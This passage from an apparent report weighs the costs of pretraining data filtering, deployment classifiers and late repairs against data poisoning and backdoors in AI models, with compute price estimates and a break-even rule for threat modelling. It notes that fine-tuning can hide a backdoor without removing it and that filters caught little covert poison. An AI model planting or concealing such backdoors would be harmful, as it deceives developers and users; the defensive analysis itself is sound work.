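| Classifiers | Writing rules and training the classifiers | 23.7% extra in 2025; perhaps 0.8% in 2026 | Easy, without retraining the main model | No protection |

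Filtering takes far more computation when it is done late. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* adds 0.83% to the computation if it is used before pretraining. A developer who decides to filter only after pretraining has to run the filter and then pretrain again, which takes about 120 times as much computation as filtering first would have added. This ratio resembles the old hundredfold rule for software, but it is calculated for only one safeguard, and a developer who is late has options that need less computation. For a model that stays on the developer's own computers, classifiers may be a better choice than retraining.

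The computation needed to run the classifiers matters more as a model gains users. If a developer eventually uses as much computation to answer users as it used for training, the 2025 classifiers would need about 29 times as much computation as the filter, and the 2026 version would need about the same amount as the filter. With heavier use, the filter would need less than either.

Removing too much text is easier to correct than missing something dangerous. The developer can fine-tune the model on the removed text, as an attacker would. Maiwald and colleagues found that this was cheap, though it slightly reduced performance on other proteins. If the filter misses something dangerous, the developer has to retrain the model, try unlearning or rely on classifiers.

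Early filtering is therefore better when the developer plans to publish the weights or fears that someone will steal them. That developer has to decide during planning, because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Classifiers are better when the developer controls access and expects the threats to change. They can also catch dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt, and the developer can relax them for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, without training a separate model.

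### Why developers combine them

Filtering and blocking fail in different circumstances, so a developer has good reason to use both. A filtered model has less to reveal if a jailbreak gets past the classifiers. Filtering cannot prevent a reply based on a dangerous document that the user pastes in, but the classifiers may stop it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a similar combination, filtering with circuit breaking, and found it more robust across their attacks than either measure alone.

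Some developers already combine measures, though they publish few details. Rathi and Radford say most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety, and Anthropic has worked on both filters and classifiers. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for the open-weight model it released in 2025, according to its documentation, quoted in Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. None of these studies put a filtered model behind classifiers and measured how much protection each added, so a developer that already uses one can't yet calculate how much the other would add.

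## What retraining costs and when early work pays for itself

A developer that decides late to filter its training data has to pretrain the model again, but many other late fixes don't require a new training run. The cost of a late fix therefore depends on how much of the earlier work the team can keep.

### Four ways to repair a trained model

The options, starting with the one that redoes the least work, are:

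1. Change the software around the model, for example by adding a filter that rejects pictures with yellow squares.
2. Fine-tune the model or edit its weights, as in the backdoor-removal experiments. The team keeps everything the model learned in pretraining.
3. Return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the team saved partway through training, and continue from there on clean data.
4. Train again from the start.

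A team would normally try them in this order and stop when its tests no longer find the flaw. It may stop too early, because fine-tuning can hide a backdoor without removing it.

The third option, returning to the last clean checkpoint, costs more the earlier the flaw entered. If a full run costs C and the flaw enters a fraction t of the way through, retraining from that checkpoint costs about C(1 − t). For a flaw that enters at 80%, that is a fifth of the cost of the full run. The formula leaves out the cost of repeating any later fine-tuning and testing.

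The team can do this only if it kept checkpoints from the run. If it saved one every 10% of the run and the flaw entered at 48%, the last clean checkpoint is from 40%, and the repair costs 0.6C instead of 0.52C. The team also needs a record of when the training program used each batch of data. The husky team's provenance record shows that a suspect picture went into versions 1.0 and 1.1, but not when in training, so the team can't use it to identify the clean checkpoints.

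Even good records may not help much, because training programs usually shuffle their data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a run, the first will appear on average about 0.4% of the way through, so returning to a checkpoint from before then saves almost none of the training. Small models are usually trained on the same data many times. The undefended pedestrian detector went through its training set 290 times, so any poisoned picture would have appeared in the first 1/290 of the run.

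Checkpoints are more useful when the flaw is confined to one stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens formed a separate stage, so fixing a flaw confined to that stage would mean repeating about 9% of the run. A team whose fine-tuning data was poisoned can go back to the pretrained model. If the flaw is in a model the team downloaded, the team has no earlier checkpoint unless the supplier provides one.

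### The price of a full run

Developers of large models seldom say how much computation they use. In December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some took considerably fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on comments by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes training after pretraining, and a commenter points out in reply that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶ operations.

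To convert the ceiling into dollars, suppose the developer rents NVIDIA H100 processors. NVIDIA rates the H100 at a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs fall well short of the peak, so assume 40%:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million processor-hours

In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The run would cost about $190 million at the first price and $245 million at the second. If the processors reached only 30% of their peak, the cost at the lower price would rise to about $254 million.

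Newer processors do not necessarily make the run cheaper. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put NVIDIA's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. At these prices, a B200 would have to do about 3.5 times as much work per hour as an H100 for the run to cost the same, though the B200 and H100 prices come from different measures.

These figures give a sense of scale, but Anthropic's actual bill depends on its own hardware and contracts. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Repeating a $190 million run would cost about 2% of that. It would also take about 58 days, assuming 69 million processor-hours on 50,000 processors.

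A small image classifier costs little to retrain. Suppose the husky classifier trains for 13 hours on one processor, the time Shafahi and colleagues listed for an ordinary CIFAR-10 run. At $2.74 an hour, that costs about $36. An H100 would probably finish sooner, since it is newer than the hardware in their 2019 experiment.

### A break-even rule

Whether early work is worth its price depends on five quantities:

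- E is the cost of the early work, which the team pays whether or not there is a flaw.
- p is the chance that the flaw is present.
- q is the chance that early work catches it when it would otherwise surface late.
- L is the late cost, including harm and redone work as well as the fix itself.
- S is the cost of fixing the flaw early, for instance by dropping a website from the list of sources.

Without early work, the expected cost is p × L. With it, the team pays E, and if the flaw is present it then pays S with probability q and L otherwise. The expected cost is E + p[qS + (1 − q)L]. Subtracting one from the other shows that early work pays when

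E < p × q × (L − S)

If p is 10%, q is 50% and a late fix costs $100,000 more than an early one, the team should spend no more than $5,000. One threat model usually covers many threats, so the team should calculate this limit for each threat and add the results.

### Staff time and flaws found

A few studies have measured how long threat modelling takes. The most realistic is *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), a small study with engineers from the vehicle maker AB Volvo. Two teams of industry experts analysed a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE and found 12 correct threats in about four hours, while a team of four used a version that starts from the most valuable assets and found 13 in about five hours.

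That comes to 12 and 20 person-hours, or 21 and 32 including each person's three hours of training. The STRIDE team also listed 15 threats with too little detail for the researchers to judge. Neither team reported a threat that was clearly wrong.

The teams differed more in what they missed. The STRIDE team found four high-priority threats, while the other team found those four plus four more. So three experienced people using a standard method missed at least half of the high-priority threats. With only two teams, the difference may be due to the people rather than the method.

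Beginners can work at a similar pace. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 master's students worked in teams to analyse a home-monitoring system for about two hours. The teams found 2.5 to 3.6 correct threats an hour, compared with 2.6 to 3 for the experts. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a threat. In *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), participants using a software tool found an average of 45 or 69 attack scenarios in about two hours, depending on the type of diagram. Individual totals ranged from 2 to 182.

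Language models have made the first draft of a threat model cheap. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that reads a program's code and produces 12 threats with detailed attack steps, in about nine minutes and for an average of $7.78. It estimates that a manual session takes several people 90 to 120 minutes, and that most systems need more than one session. The drafts still need checking, because a panel of language-model raters accepted only 29% of the links that the system drew between its attack steps and a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

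*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring q. The researchers gave two tools the diagrams of two applications in which the makers had planted a total of 70 flaws for practice. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool listed threats that covered 39 of the flaws (56%), but none of the ten in an AI customer-support feature. The researchers' own tool, which uses a language model, covered 65 in its best configuration, including all ten.

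Coverage is probably higher than q, because a team still has to act on a threat after listing it. The study did not penalise either tool for listing irrelevant threats, which someone has to read. It also tested flaws in finished applications, so it gives no direct evidence about poisoned training data.

### Two models worked through

In the examples below, p is a guess and q is a round number close to the Microsoft tool's coverage. Staff time is assumed to cost $100 an hour.

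For the husky classifier, threat modelling takes 32 person-hours, the same as the larger Volvo team spent, including the team's training. Repairing the model late harms nobody and takes $36 of computation, plus a day's work to find the bad pictures and test the new version.

For the large language model, the early work includes filtering the training data. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% as much computation as training, which would cost about $1.6 million here, and staff time brings the total for the early work to $2 million. Fixing the problem late takes another full training run, which costs $190 million.

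| | Husky classifier | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Early work, E | $3,200 | $2 million |
| Chance the flaw is present, p | 5% | 5% |
| Chance early work catches it, q | 50% | 50% |
| Late cost, L | $836 | $190 million |
| Early fix, S | $100 | $1 million |
| Early work is worth up to | $18 | $4.7 million |
| Does it pay? | No | Yes |

Better guesses about p and q would not change the answer for the classifier, because even if the flaw were certain and the threat model certain to catch it, the team would save only $736. An automated threat model at $7.78 would pay for itself if somebody could read it in six minutes. With p and q as in the table, however, early work would pay for itself if the flaw did at least about $127,000 of damage. Misidentifying a husky is unlikely to do that much, but a pedestrian detector that misses a person could do far more, even if retraining it costs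 almost as little.

The large model's result is much less secure. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Early work is worth up to | Does $2 million pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.7 million | Yes |
| The flaw also does $100 million of harm | $7.2 million | Yes |
| p is 1% | $0.9 million | No |
| q is 6% | $0.6 million | No |
| The flaw enters in the last 9% of the run | $0.4 million | No |
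| A $3 million fine-tuning repair works | $0.05 million | No |

The 6% is the best result Draganov and colleagues' filters achieved against covert poison. If the poison were conspicuous enough for a filter to catch all of it, early work would be worth up to $9.5 million.

The last row matters most, because a successful cheap repair removes nearly all the advantage of acting early. If the developer tries the $3 million repair first and retrains only when it fails, the filter pays for itself only if the repair has less than about a 59% chance of working. Nobody knows how likely the repair is to work on a backdoor that entered during pretraining.

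Most of the $2 million pays for the filter. If the developer instead spent ten times as long on its threat model as the larger Volvo team, at a cost of $32,000, and left out a risky source as a result, the work would pay for itself in every row of the table, although several pessimistic assumptions together could still reverse the result. The case for thinking about attacks before training is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular expensive control.

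### What else can change the answer

Scheduled retraining lowers L. If a team trains a new version every month anyway, it can remove the bad pictures before the next run at little extra cost, and the late cost is mainly the harm done in the meantime. But until somebody finds the bad pictures, every scheduled run will use them again.

Falling training costs lower L further. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. If that continues, a developer that discovers the flaw a year later could train an equally capable replacement for about $32 million, and early work would have been worth only about $0.8 million. This saving comes entirely from algorithms and assumes no fall in hardware prices, since the EconoTimes index for H100 rentals had risen 4.6% in the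 month to mid-October. If the flaw surfaces within a few weeks of training, neither better algorithms nor cheaper hardware would lower the cost of retraining much.

Delaying a launch raises E. If the large model would earn $1 million a day and the early work delays its launch by three days, E rises to $5 million and the work no longer pays for itself. But a late repair can interrupt sales. If the developer has to withdraw the model for the 58 days of retraining, it loses another $58 million, and early work is worth up to $6.2 million. Threat modelling need not delay the launch if the team does it while still collecting data.

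The rule's result also depends on whose costs L includes. A company may never pay for the harm to people whose photos it misused or who were injured because a detector was misled. A company that counts only its own losses will do less early work than the total harm would justify.

The least certain number in both examples is p, because nobody knows how likely these attacks are. A team can instead calculate how likely the flaw would have to be for the early work to pay for itself. This break-even probability is about 2%, or one run in 47, for the large model in the first table, and about one in 3,000 for the $32,000 threat model.
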